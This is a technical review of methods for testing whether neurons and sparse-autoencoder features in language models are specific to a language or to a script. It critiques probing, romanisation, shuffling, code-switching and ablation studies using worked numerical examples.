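An effect of 8% from one neuron out of 12,288 is large, and it is much better evidence than a probe's score that the model relies on the neuron for French. It doesn't show that the neuron is for French in general, since removing a neuron for formal French would also raise the loss on formal French text. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect of one of them is 40 times smaller. With only two figures, this may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if larger models spread the same work over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues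 describe such splitting for other properties, where a small model has one coarse neuron and a larger model has several finer ones.

They don't claim to have proved that the neuron responds only to French. A rare second meaning might appear once in millions of tokens, and no labelled collection of this size would contain it. They give the example of a neuron in an early layer of the smallest model. In 300 million tokens of test text, it was active on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 could easily have mistaken it for a German neuron.

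### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

When no neuron matches a label exactly, precision and recall can help explain the mismatch. A neuron with high recall and low precision is active on nearly all the text the label covers and on much other text, so it may respond to a broader property. A neuron with low recall and high precision may respond to a narrower one.

Both patterns appeared in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The search for passive verbs found a neuron that was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. The search for verbs found a neuron that was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs.

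Suppose Europarl's nine languages are equally common. A neuron that responds to French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese has a recall of 1 as a French detector and a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4. A neuron that responds only to French text about fishing, say 10% of the French texts, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Both neurons look like poor matches by F1 alone, but precision and recall show whether to look for a broader or narrower label.

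These patterns are only hints, because low precision can also come from a neuron with several unrelated meanings, as Gurnee and colleagues saw in their neurons for compound words. The patterns also depend on the cut-off, since raising it usually increases precision and lowers recall. Gurnee and colleagues' probes gave the positive and negative groups equal total weight, which favours recall when there are fewer positives.

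### Why titles scored too well

A neuron can have a high F1 for a label that is far too narrow. One property in the study was whether a token belongs to the title of a scientific paper, and the best neuron for it had an F1 above 0.95. But when the researchers counted that neuron's activations, less than half were on paper titles and the rest were on section titles.

The reason lies in how the test set is put together. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the set, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of negatives that activate the neuron. Then

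$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a neuron is active on exactly 22 of the first 1,024 tokens of a paper, 10 in the title and 12 in section titles, its precision as a title detector is $10/22 \approx 0.45$ in the running text. A test set might instead take 26% of its tokens from titles, the average share for this group of properties in the study, and the other 74% at random from the remaining text. Section titles make up only 12 of every 1,014 negatives, so the neuron is active on a fraction $f \approx 0.012$ of the negatives, which gives a precision of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.98.

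Two choices produce the high score. Titles are rare in real text but common in the test set, so each counts for much more than it would in use. Random negatives are also nearly all easy, because a random token is rarely from a section title. If half the negatives came from section titles, the same neuron would have a precision of 0.41 and an F1 of 0.58.

The remedy is to pick negatives that resemble the positives in everything except the label. Gurnee and colleagues did this for some properties. For example, when they searched for neurons that mark numerators of fractions, they drew half the negatives from denominators. Most properties have no such obvious opposite, and the paper gives politicians as an example. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to people in general will do well. Using other people's names would rule out that neuron, but not one that responds to anything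 political, so a good set of negatives needs both random tokens and names.

A candidate language neuron's likely false positives are texts in related languages or in languages with the same script. In a collection where a ninth of the texts are Arabic and 1% of the others are Persian or Urdu, a neuron that is active on all texts in the Arabic alphabet, and only on those, would reach an F1 of 0.96 as an Arabic detector. If half the other texts were Persian or Urdu, its F1 would drop to 0.33 with no change to the neuron or the network.

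The mix of texts affects simpler rules in the same way. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which introduces a language model trained mainly for Tamil, assigns a neuron to a language if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activate it most come from passages in that language. If the 20 tokens were independent, a neuron unrelated to language would be labelled Tamil 0.6% of the time when half of all tokens were Tamil, and 63% of the time when 80% were. In Google's Gemma models, the same analysis found that neurons whose top tokens came from more than one language responded to shared topics, such as news of police violence in Tamil and English.

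### Spelling and country in one neuron

Labelled text shows which texts activate a neuron, but not which words in them are responsible. In the first layer of a network, researchers can sometimes identify those words from the weights. Gibson (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small, another general language model, in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*.

Six of the attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a wide stretch of preceding text, and what a token says matters little to how much attention it gets. Their combined contribution to neuron $j$ is then roughly a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens,

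$$\sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i \, c_j(x_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_i$ depends on the position and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed amount for each token in the vocabulary. The method needs a single "calibration text" to estimate some scaling factors. After that, one can list the tokens with the largest positive and negative $c_j$ for any neuron, without a labelled corpus.

Gibson names neuron 704 "Commonwealth vs American English". Tokens that raise it include "favour", "colour" and "organisation", while "favor", "color" and "organization" lower it. "BBC", "NHS", "Liverpool" and "Melbourne" also raise it, and "Texas" lowers it, so the neuron does not respond only to the variety of English. An article about British hospitals in American spelling would contain words that raise the neuron and words that lower it, and the result would depend on how many of each there were. In a labelled set of British and American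 newspapers, spelling, country and source would all vary together, so the neuron would appear to predict any of them.

The approximation covers only these six heads, and Gibson applied it at one position with "the" as the current token. Applying it in later layers would be harder because a neuron's input there no longer splits into a fixed amount per token. Even so, the lists are an easy way to find confounds that nobody thought to label.

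### Arabic neurons in Llama 3.1

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the 2026 study of Llama 3.1, used a different kind of collection to search the 8-billion-parameter version for language neurons. The researchers asked the model for the opposites of six words, including "big", "fast" and "cold", in nine languages. The 54 prompts have the same content in every language, so topic and genre can't explain a difference between languages.

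The score also differs from a probe's. For each neuron $j$, it starts from an attribution, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the output:

$$\mathrm{attr}_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}.$$

Here $m$ is the total score of the five most likely next tokens, and the derivative comes from a simplified copy of the model in which linear steps replace the nonlinear ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random Arabic prompt has a higher attribution than a random prompt in another language. A value of 1 means all six Arabic prompts have higher attributions than the other 48, and a value of 0, which is equally informative, means they all have lower ones. Chance is 0.5.

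Hundreds of neurons scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for some language, and several reached exactly 1 for Arabic. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the prompts were independent, an unrelated neuron would rank the six Arabic ones first about once in 25.8 million cases, because there are that many ways to choose six prompts out of 54.

The six prompts in each language are not really independent, because they repeat one question with a single word changed. Any word in that question separates the languages perfectly. For English, one of the neurons with a score of 1 is described as responding to "tokens corresponding to 'Answer'". For German, another responds to "Ant", the beginning of the German word for "answer". The English prompts end with "Answer:", and the German ones probably end with the German equivalent. These two neurons may be responding to a word in the template rather than to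 the language, and parallel prompts built from only one question are not enough to distinguish the two. A few hundred different parallel sentences would be a much better test.

The neuron whose description mentions religious or formal Arabic also scored 1. On average, it contributed 9.42% of the output score on the Arabic prompts and 0.01% on the others. A question about the opposite of "big" has nothing to do with religion, so the neuron doesn't need a religious context to contribute. It could still be responding to formality, since written questions of this kind usually use standard Arabic rather than a dialect, or to the Arabic alphabet, which no other language among the nine uses.

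In an earlier project, a language model wrote the descriptions from examples of each neuron's activations. The descriptions often match the neurons' behaviour only loosely. The description of one neuron with a perfect score for German mentions "French or German phrases", although the neuron's attribution was lower on the French prompts than on any German prompt.

A further confound is that Llama answers each prompt in the language of the question, so a neuron that recognises Arabic gets the same labels as one that helps to write it. The language neurons were most numerous in the last layers, close to the output, which suggests that many of them help to produce words. A text classifier outputs a class instead of words, so it wouldn't have this confound, and one might expect fewer such neurons in its last layers. Arabic questions that ask for an English answer would separate the two roles in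 Llama.

The researchers found no single neuron that controls the output language by itself. One neuron contributed 24% of the output score on the Hindi prompts, but that was apparently not enough. The method can find single neurons with a decisive effect when they exist. In a different task, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, changing one neuron was enough to replace the capital with the state's name in most examples. The output language seems to depend on many neurons, so a perfect score for one Arabic neuron is weak evidence of how much the model's behaviour in Arabic depends on it.

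## Changing the text while keeping its content

Editing the texts can show whether a unit responds to Arabic or to the Arabic alphabet, which a second corpus can't do. A researcher rewrites the Arabic sentences in Latin letters, runs them through the same network, and checks whether the unit is still active. The topic, source and meaning are unchanged, so they can't explain a change in the unit's activity.

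Researchers have tried such edits mainly on general language models and sometimes on pretrained encoders. None of the results below come from a finished text classifier, although the same edits would work there. For example, one could romanise the emotion classifier's Arabic texts and see how its 111 Arabic-only neurons respond.

### Four kinds of edit

Parallel text tests whether topic or source explains a difference between languages. If every language has the same sentences, a unit that responds to sport should be about equally active in all of them. Parallel text also allows a stricter permutation test, which swaps the language labels only within a pair of translations. But most of the text is translated. FLORES, for example, consists of English sentences and their translations, so its Hindi sentences are about things like a housing dispute in Oakland and a footballer in Barcelona. A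 unit that responds to translated Hindi, or to foreign names in Hindi spelling, would look like a Hindi unit.

Romanising a text tests whether a unit responds to its script. But it also replaces nearly every token and often changes the number of tokens, so a unit that stops activating may have been responding to either the script or particular tokens.

Word shuffling keeps the words and the script but removes the grammar. A unit that stays active on shuffled text doesn't depend on word order, but one that stops may have depended on it or may be reacting to unnatural text.

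Code-switching puts a word of one language into a sentence of another, which tests whether a unit responds to the current word or to the text around it. But this also introduces a switch between languages, and a unit could respond to that. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes a search for such neurons using average precision on texts that mix two languages.

For a candidate "Hindi unit", the main alternatives make different predictions:

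| Text | Unit for Hindi | Unit for the Devanagari script | Unit for a few common Hindi words in Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hindi | active | active | active |
| Hindi without those words | active | active | inactive |
| Hindi in Latin letters | active | inactive | inactive |
| Marathi, also in Devanagari | inactive | active | mostly inactive |

Romanisation alone can't distinguish the last two columns. That requires the second or fourth row.

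### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues combined parallel text, romanisation and shuffling to study four general language models: Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma with 2 and 9 billion.

For the romanisation test, they took the same FLORES+ sentences in 11 languages and converted the non-Latin ones with ICU, a standard program that replaces characters by fixed rules. One version kept the accents and other marks that ICU adds to letters, and another removed them. The researchers then ran the LAPE search separately on the native and romanised texts, for neurons in the feed-forward blocks and for sparse-autoencoder features. They compared the resulting lists $A$ and $B$ with Jaccard similarity, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

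$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard similarity $J$ is lower than the share of units that two lists have in common. For lists of equal length, that share is $2J/(1+J)$, so a similarity of 0.3 means that 46% of the units on each list are also on the other.

The similarity between native and romanised lists was mostly below 0.3. Verma and colleagues give about 0.11 for the smaller Llama and 0.25 for the larger one, which would mean the lists share 20% and 40% of their units. The similarity between romanised lists and the English list was close to zero. In the smaller Llama, the neuron lists were most similar around layer 9, at about 0.3, while the feature lists differed in every layer.

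After shuffling, the similarity was about 0.60, meaning that about 75% of the units were in common. It often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, and for languages written in Cyrillic. The researchers conclude that the units are tied to script and depend little on word order.

The paper calls the native and romanised lists "near-disjoint", which seems too strong for the larger model, because a substantial minority of its units stayed on the list after the change of script. Two random lists that each contain 1% of all neurons would have a similarity of only about 0.005, or somewhat more here, since only frequently active neurons were eligible.

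The comparison with shuffling is also not fully direct, because the shuffling experiment added sentences from two other collections, XNLI and PAWS-X, and a larger sample makes any list more stable. The study doesn't report how similar two lists are when they come from two halves of the same unedited text, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.60 and 1 comes from shuffling.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai are normally written without spaces between words, and the paper does not explain how such sentences were divided into words. If the program split them at spaces, many sentences would have stayed almost unchanged, so high similarity would be expected. Korean and Russian use spaces, so this can't explain the whole result.

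The added collections also bring back a link between language and source. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean texts include sentences from PAWS-X but none from XNLI, while the Hindi, Thai and Russian texts include sentences from XNLI but none from PAWS-X. A unit that responds to the style of one collection could therefore look specific to that collection's languages, and would probably still look that way after shuffling.

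### Leaving the list without falling silent

Each list comes from its own search, so a unit can leave it in at least two ways without falling silent.

One reason a feature can leave the list is the cut-off. The search for sparse-autoencoder features required activity in at least 98% of the sentences in some language. A Hindi feature that was active in 99% of the sentences in native script and 96% of the romanised ones would leave the list, although its behaviour hardly changed.

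The other is the comparison between languages, because the romanised search also changed the script of the other non-Latin languages. For example, a unit might be equally active on all text in Latin letters and inactive on everything else. In the native search it is active only on English and Spanish, so its LAPE is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and it may well be selected as an English unit. In the romanised search it is active on all 11 languages, so its LAPE rises to the maximum, $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$, and it is no longer selected.

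This unit responds identically to romanised Hindi and English, but it adds nothing to the overlap between the romanised Hindi and English lists. A near-zero overlap is therefore weak evidence that the models process romanised Hindi differently from English.

The English neurons suggest that this happened. English is already in Latin letters, so the English sentences, and every neuron's response to them, should have been the same in both searches. Yet Verma and colleagues found a set of English neurons that appeared only in the native search, and used it in a later experiment. These neurons must have dropped off the list because of changes in the other languages or in the cut-off. Some may be units for Latin letters, like the one above. That would support the view that script matters, but not the claim that the units had stopped responding.

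Spanish can serve as a control because romanisation changes at most its accents. The similarity for Hindi should be compared with that for Spanish rather than with 1. The paper reports that Spanish had a higher overlap than the other languages, as one would expect if script matters.

A more direct test would measure how often each unit on the native list is active on romanised Hindi. Suppose a unit is active on 60% of native Hindi tokens. If it is also active on 55% of romanised Hindi tokens, but rarely on other romanised languages, it responds to something about Hindi that does not depend on the script. If it is active on only 2% of romanised Hindi tokens, it responds to the script or the specific tokens.

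The paper's appendix does not report these rates, only how activation rates and entropies are distributed over each whole list and over the units shared by both. These distributions shift after romanisation, but they don't show what happened to the units that dropped off the list. So the study is good evidence that the outcome of a LAPE search depends on script, but whether a typical "Hindi neuron" stops responding to romanised Hindi is still open.

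### Machine spelling and human spelling

ICU also romanises text differently from how people do. It converts the Hindi word for "time" to "samaya", because each letter carries a vowel by default, but people write "samay", as they pronounce it. Urdu normally leaves out short vowels, so converting it letter by letter produces words that are mostly consonants. The problem may be worse for Japanese, because ICU's general rule for Chinese characters gives their Mandarin pronunciation. Unless the researchers treated Japanese separately, its romanised version would mix two languages. Verma and colleagues mention Dakshina, a collection of South Asian text, as a way to study more natural romanisation, but report no results from it.

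Unfamiliar spelling matters because a model that can't read romanised Hindi has no reason to activate a Hindi unit, however abstract the unit is. The researchers checked comprehension by having the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares them with a reference translation and is higher for better ones:

| Source language | Llama 1B, native | Llama 1B, romanised | Llama 8B, native | Llama 8B, romanised |
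|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The paper concludes that the larger models understand romanised text and that a lack of training data therefore can't explain the different lists. This is convincing for Russian and partly so for Hindi. The models seem to have understood little of the Japanese and Urdu, and the smaller Llama, which most of the main results come from, did poorly on Hindi too. The similarity of the lists also rose from 0.11 to 0.25 as comprehension improved, although the two models differ in many other ways.

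Serbian avoids most of these problems, because people use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet for it every day, and one converts to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested 30 sets of sentences on five general language models from the Gemma 3 family. He recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token and again used Jaccard similarity:

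| Pair of sentences | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two alphabets | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same language and alphabet | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, two alphabets | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same language and alphabet | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two alphabets | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the alphabet altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The similarity across alphabets also grew with model size, from 0.50 to 0.65. Karne's result seems to contradict that of Verma and colleagues, possibly because the two studies compared different features. Karne compared all active features, most of which presumably concern meaning, whereas the earlier study compared only those selected for being specific to a language. Features for meaning could survive a change of alphabet even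 if language-specific ones do not.

The lower half of the table is more relevant to language-specific units. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets share as many features as unrelated sentences in the same alphabet, and more than Serbian and English sentences do. Some features therefore seem to respond to Serbian in either alphabet. They could also respond to Slavic languages in general, or to anything that isn't English. Testing Polish or Russian sentences would help distinguish these possibilities. The 0.28 for sentences in the same alphabet also includes pairs of English sentences, and the averages are rough because they come from 30 sets.

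Two studies of text generation show a further link between native and Latin scripts. *RomanLens* (2025) read out a language model's provisional predictions layer by layer and found romanised words in the last six or seven layers, before the model produced native script, though not for Chinese. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues averaged a general model's activations for native and romanised versions of the same Hindi and Arabic sentences, then added the difference between the two averages to every layer. This usually switched the script of the output and largely preserved its meaning.

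They also traced the choice of script to a few attention heads in the later layers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, copying the activations of five heads from a run on native Hindi into a run on romanised Hindi made the model answer in Devanagari every time when they did this at every token. Copying the activations only at the first token worked in 36% of cases. No small group of heads had a similar effect in the other direction. Some units near the end of a language model may therefore look Hindi-specific because they help write Devanagari, which a text classifier never has to do.

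### Interfering with the selected neurons

Verma and colleagues also tested whether their neurons affect what the models do. They measured perplexity ($e^{\text{loss}}$, which is higher when a model predicts text less well) on 100 sentences per language. They report the perplexity after changing the neurons divided by the perplexity before.

In the first experiment, they ran Hindi text through the models and replaced the activations of selected Hindi neurons with those neurons' averages on English text. They did the reverse for English. Some of the neurons were only on the native list, and others were on both the native and the romanised list:

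| Text and neurons | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native list only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, both lists | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English, native list only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, both lists | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Replacing the same number of random neurons in the two Llama models gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00. Replacing the neurons that were only on the native Hindi list clearly had a much larger effect, but perplexity fell by 69% in the smaller model and rose almost eightfold in the larger one. The researchers attribute the fall to a switch to fluent English, which is easier for the model to predict. They say the larger model's text sometimes switched to other languages, such as Bengali. The first explanation works only if they measured perplexity on text that the model wrote, because a model that leans towards English should do worse on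 fixed Hindi sentences. The paper describes the measurement as perplexity on FLORES+ examples, so it is unclear which text was used.

The paper also draws conflicting conclusions. It concludes in the main text that neurons that survive a change of script are more necessary for generating text, but in the appendix that representations not tied to script are not causally important. The Llama results support the appendix, because replacing neurons on both lists changed little. In Gemma, however, those neurons had the larger effect on Hindi.

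The second experiment set neurons from the shuffling test's lists to zero. Removing the Hindi neurons that were listed both before and after shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.79 in the smaller Llama and 4.35 in the larger one, compared with 1.06 and 1.02 for random neurons. The ratios for Chinese were about 1.2 in both models. The French results were less clear, and in the larger Llama, removing French neurons had no more effect than removing random ones ($p = 0.81$).

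The text the models wrote after this ablation may be the best evidence about script. Hindi words began in Devanagari and continued in Latin letters. In one continuation, the first letter of "Lockwood" was in Devanagari and the rest was in English spelling. The researchers saw no such mixing within words after removing random neurons or neurons that had appeared only before shuffling. Some of the selected neurons therefore seem to help keep a word in one script.

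In Gemma, the effects of random sets of neurons vary too much for a single set to be a sufficient baseline. Setting random neurons to zero divided perplexity by about three for English and by more than six for Chinese, while another random set tripled it for Chinese. The study reports $p$-values as low as $10^{-130}$, but these come from comparing one selected set with one random set over 100 sentences, so they show only that the difference between those two sets would recur on similar sentences. Showing that the selected set is unusual would require drawing many random sets and counting how many have as large an effect.

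The starting perplexities are also oddly high. For English text in the smaller Llama, one ablation multiplied perplexity by 1.116, an increase of 272, which implies a starting value of around 2,350. Other rows of the same table imply almost the same value. Language models normally score in the tens on ordinary English prose. Unless the paper measured perplexity in some unusual way, the model was predicting very poorly even before the ablation, so the ratios may not carry over to normal operation.

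In a separate analysis, Verma and colleagues tried to predict properties such as language family, syntax and sound system from each neuron's average activation in a language. Neurons on both the native and the romanised list gave the best predictions, which suggests that they carry more general information about language. But each test covered only a handful of languages, and the researchers kept the highest score within each group of properties, which favours chance matches.

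### A Korean noun after a Spanish sentence

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used parallel text to find language-specific features and code-switching to test them. They worked with general language models: two Gemma 2 models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their measure of "monolinguality" is the average activation of feature $s$ in language $L$ minus the mean of its averages in the other languages:

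$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \ne L}\mu_s^I,$$

where $K$ is the number of languages. They computed it on the same 100 FLORES sentences in ten languages and ranked the features. One feature in the smaller Gemma, for example, had an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and 1.98 on Thai, and less than 1 on each of the other six. Its $\nu$ for Chinese is therefore about 15.4. The shared characters could explain the response to Japanese, but not the response to Thai.

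Unlike LAPE, $\nu$ measures activation strength, and it does not require the feature to have low activation in other languages. A feature that averages 100 in French and 80 in every other language has a $\nu$ of 20 and ranks above the Chinese feature. In six layers of the smaller Gemma, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. The choice of languages also does not rule out that a feature responds to script rather than language, since Thai, Korean and Arabic each have a script that no other language in the set uses.

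For the code-switching test, GPT-4o wrote five sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and the researchers replaced that noun with its equivalent in other languages. For instance, an English sentence about a museum visit ended in the Spanish, Korean or Thai word for "gallery". They compared a feature's activation on the noun at the end of the sentence with its activation on the noun alone.

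When a Spanish sentence came before French or Korean nouns, the Spanish feature became more active on those nouns, though still less than on Spanish ones. The French and Korean features became less active on the nouns of their own languages. Both effects were greater in deeper layers, and greater for French than for Korean. Deng and colleagues suggest that French is affected more because it resembles Spanish.

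The Spanish feature doesn't respond only to the current token, because its activation on a Korean noun changes when a Spanish sentence comes first. It could still be responding to script, since the Spanish sentence is in Latin letters and attention can carry that information forward to the noun. The French nouns are better evidence because they are in Latin letters even when they stand alone. But a noun alone has no context, and *any* sentence in front of it might change the activation. The test should therefore also include the same Korean noun after a Portuguese or English sentence. If the Spanish feature's activation rises only after Spanish, the feature follows Spanish context. With five sentences per language, even a clear difference would need to be repeated on more text.

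Later work found a similar effect before the script changes. *SASFT* (2025) examined unexpected switches to Chinese by language models. The Chinese feature's pre-activation, its value before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, rose over the tokens leading up to the first Chinese one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports the same rise in five models. It also reports that removing the feature's direction at the token before the switch made the models switch less often, while removing the feature of an unrelated language had almost no effect. So the feature's value can rise without a Chinese character at the current position, though the feature may be helping to produce the next one.

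Deng and colleagues also removed the top two features of each language, which raised the models' loss on that language much more than on the others. In some layers of the smaller Gemma, removing both French features together increased the loss on French by more than the sum of the separate increases. Removing one unit at a time can therefore underestimate a unit's importance. These effects don't show whether a feature responds to language or script either, since removing a feature for the Thai alphabet would also mainly raise the loss on Thai.

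### Japanese neurons in a Persian encoder

Parallel text also rules out a difference in topic as the reason ParsBERT, the Persian-only encoder, has many "Japanese-specific" neurons. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* ran the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences through it in eight languages. Arabic, Hindi and Russian had only a few language-specific neurons, and English, French, German and Turkish had none.

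The four languages without neurons are the four written in Latin script. LAPE alone could produce much of this pattern. A neuron that is equally active on the four Latin-script languages and inactive on the rest has a LAPE of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while one that responds to a script used by only one language in the set has a LAPE of 0. The search selects for low LAPE, so it will favour the second kind, and the Latin-script languages will appear to have no neurons of their own. Contact with Persian doesn't explain the division, because Turkish has influenced Persian for almost a thousand years and has no neurons, while Japanese has had practically no contact with Persian and has the most.

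The encoder still contains some information about each language. Probes recovered the most for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, a moderate amount for English, and less for French, German and Turkish. Probing is a different method, but it produced nearly the same division by script.

Script doesn't explain why Japanese has so many more neurons than Hindi or Russian, which also use different scripts from Persian. The paper also mentions that Japanese shares few word pieces with Persian. A more specific possible explanation is unknown tokens. ParsBERT's tokeniser learned its vocabulary from Persian text, and tokenisers of this type replace a word with a single "unknown" marker if they can't build it from pieces they know. If most Japanese words become this marker, a "Japanese" neuron may just be responding to the marker.

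The study's counting rule would then exaggerate the difference, because it assigns each selected neuron only to the language for which its preference is strongest. Suppose the marker replaced 70% of Japanese words, 50% of Hindi words and 30% of Russian words. Every neuron that responds to the marker would count as Japanese, and Hindi and Russian would get only neurons that respond to something else.

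Repeating the same marker many times could add still more, because it gives the network very uniform input. A coordinate of a layer's output might then be above zero on all Japanese tokens but on only half of the tokens in the other seven languages. With the usual threshold of zero, its LAPE would be 2.04, against a maximum of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The coordinate is hardly selective, but a search that takes a fixed percentage of neurons will include it if few others score lower.

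The paper doesn't report how often the marker occurs in each language, so neither explanation can be confirmed. Counting the markers would take a few minutes. If the marker is common in Japanese, the next step would be to put it into ordinary Persian sentences and see whether the "Japanese" neurons activate. If it is rare, Chinese sentences would be a useful test, because they share many characters with Japanese but little grammar.

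## Switching units off

Editing a text can show what activates a unit, but not whether the network uses that activation. Switching the unit off (ablation) tests this, though a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the unit's label is correct.

### Needed, sufficient or redundant

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes by the sign of a sum of units. One unit, $u$, is 1 on texts from one class and −1 on texts from the other. Ablation can test whether the finished classifier needs $u$, whether $u$ would be enough without any other unit, and whether the other units hold the same information, so that a retrained classification layer could do without $u$. The answers need not agree:

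| How the classifier decides | All units | $u$ fixed at zero | $u$ fixed at zero, then retrained | Only $u$ left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By $u$; no other unit has the information | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| By $u$; there is an unused copy of $u$ | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| By the sum of $u$ and a copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By the sum of 101 weak units, including $u$ | 98% | 98% | 98% | 60% |

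(In the last row, each unit is right on 60% of texts, independently of the others.)

The most misleading case is a classifier that adds $u$ and a copy of $u$. Removing $u$ alone does not reduce accuracy, even though $u$ contributes half of every decision. Only removing both units would reveal that contribution. The two French features that Deng and colleagues removed behaved somewhat like such a pair.

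### The sentiment neuron

A long-running disagreement about one neuron comes largely from mixing up these questions. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's state at the end of each text and noticed that one unit mattered far more than the rest. A cut-off on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They inferred that this unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains.

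They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The reviews became mostly positive or mostly negative, although some of the negative ones still contained praise.

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the same network and retrained the classifier with and without the neuron:

| Units available to the classifier | SST (sentences from film reviews) | IMDB (whole film reviews) |
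|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by half a point on IMDB and by about 0.6 points on two other review collections. On SST, the classifier got about two more sentences right without it, in a test set of about 1,800. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 random neurons. Most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone, and about 98% of such random sets would not include it.

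So the neuron is nearly sufficient, but the rest of the network holds the same information. This contradicts the inference that one number holds almost all of the information, but not the accuracy figures behind that inference. The comparison with random neurons also shows that this neuron is clearly unusual, because it performs almost as well as 100 others.

The researchers retrained the classifier each time, so the table doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on the neuron. The original gave the neuron an unusually large weight, so fixing the neuron at zero without retraining would probably have lowered the score by much more than half a point.

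The table also doesn't show what the neuron responds to, since removing it would do the same damage whether it tracked the sentiment of the whole review or only of the last few words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, accuracy with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30%. The network's final state seems to reflect the most recent sentiment words more than the review as a whole. The test used all the units, so it doesn't show what the sentiment neuron does by itself, but "sentiment of the last few words" might be a better name for it.

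### What to compare the damage with

Setting thousands of neurons to zero can harm a network regardless of what those neurons do, so the usual control is to zero the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Verma and colleagues' results for Gemma showed that one random set is not enough. Even three sets can't give a p-value below 0.25, by the formula for shuffled labels.

Random neurons may also be more or less active than the selected ones. Fixing a neuron at zero changes its activation less if it was already silent on most texts. It therefore also helps to choose random neurons whose activations change about as much as those of the selected ones.

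Off-target languages are another control. If removing the "Arabic" neurons harms Dutch just as much, the neurons are important but not specific to Arabic.

The replacement value affects both controls. Take a neuron with an average activation of 5 on language A and 3 on language B:

| Replacement | Average change on A | Average change on B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | −3 |
| Average over both languages (4) | −1 | +1 |
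| Average on B (3) | −2 | 0 |

Zero is a natural "off" value only for a neuron that is normally at zero when it isn't signalling anything. Replacing the neuron's value with its overall average keeps it in its usual range but disturbs language B as much as language A. Replacing it with its average on B barely affects B, so low damage on B is partly a consequence of the method. Measuring the damage on a third language, not used to choose the neuron or the replacement value, would be more informative.

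### The sport unit as a language unit again

None of these controls protects against an unbalanced corpus. In the earlier example, 80% of the texts in language A and 20% of those in B were about sport, and the rest were about politics. Suppose that removing the sport unit costs 10 percentage points of accuracy on sport texts and none on politics texts, in both languages. The losses are then

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8 \text{ points in A}, \qquad 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2 \text{ points in B}.$$

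The damage looks four times as large in A as in B, although the unit does the same job in both languages. Switching off a random set of units would probably have almost no effect in either language, which makes the result look stronger. The off-target control also seems to confirm it, since B loses only 2 points.

| Unit removed | A sport | A politics | B sport | B politics | All A | All B | A, topics balanced | B, topics balanced |
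|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport unit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Language-A unit | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| A-sport unit | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

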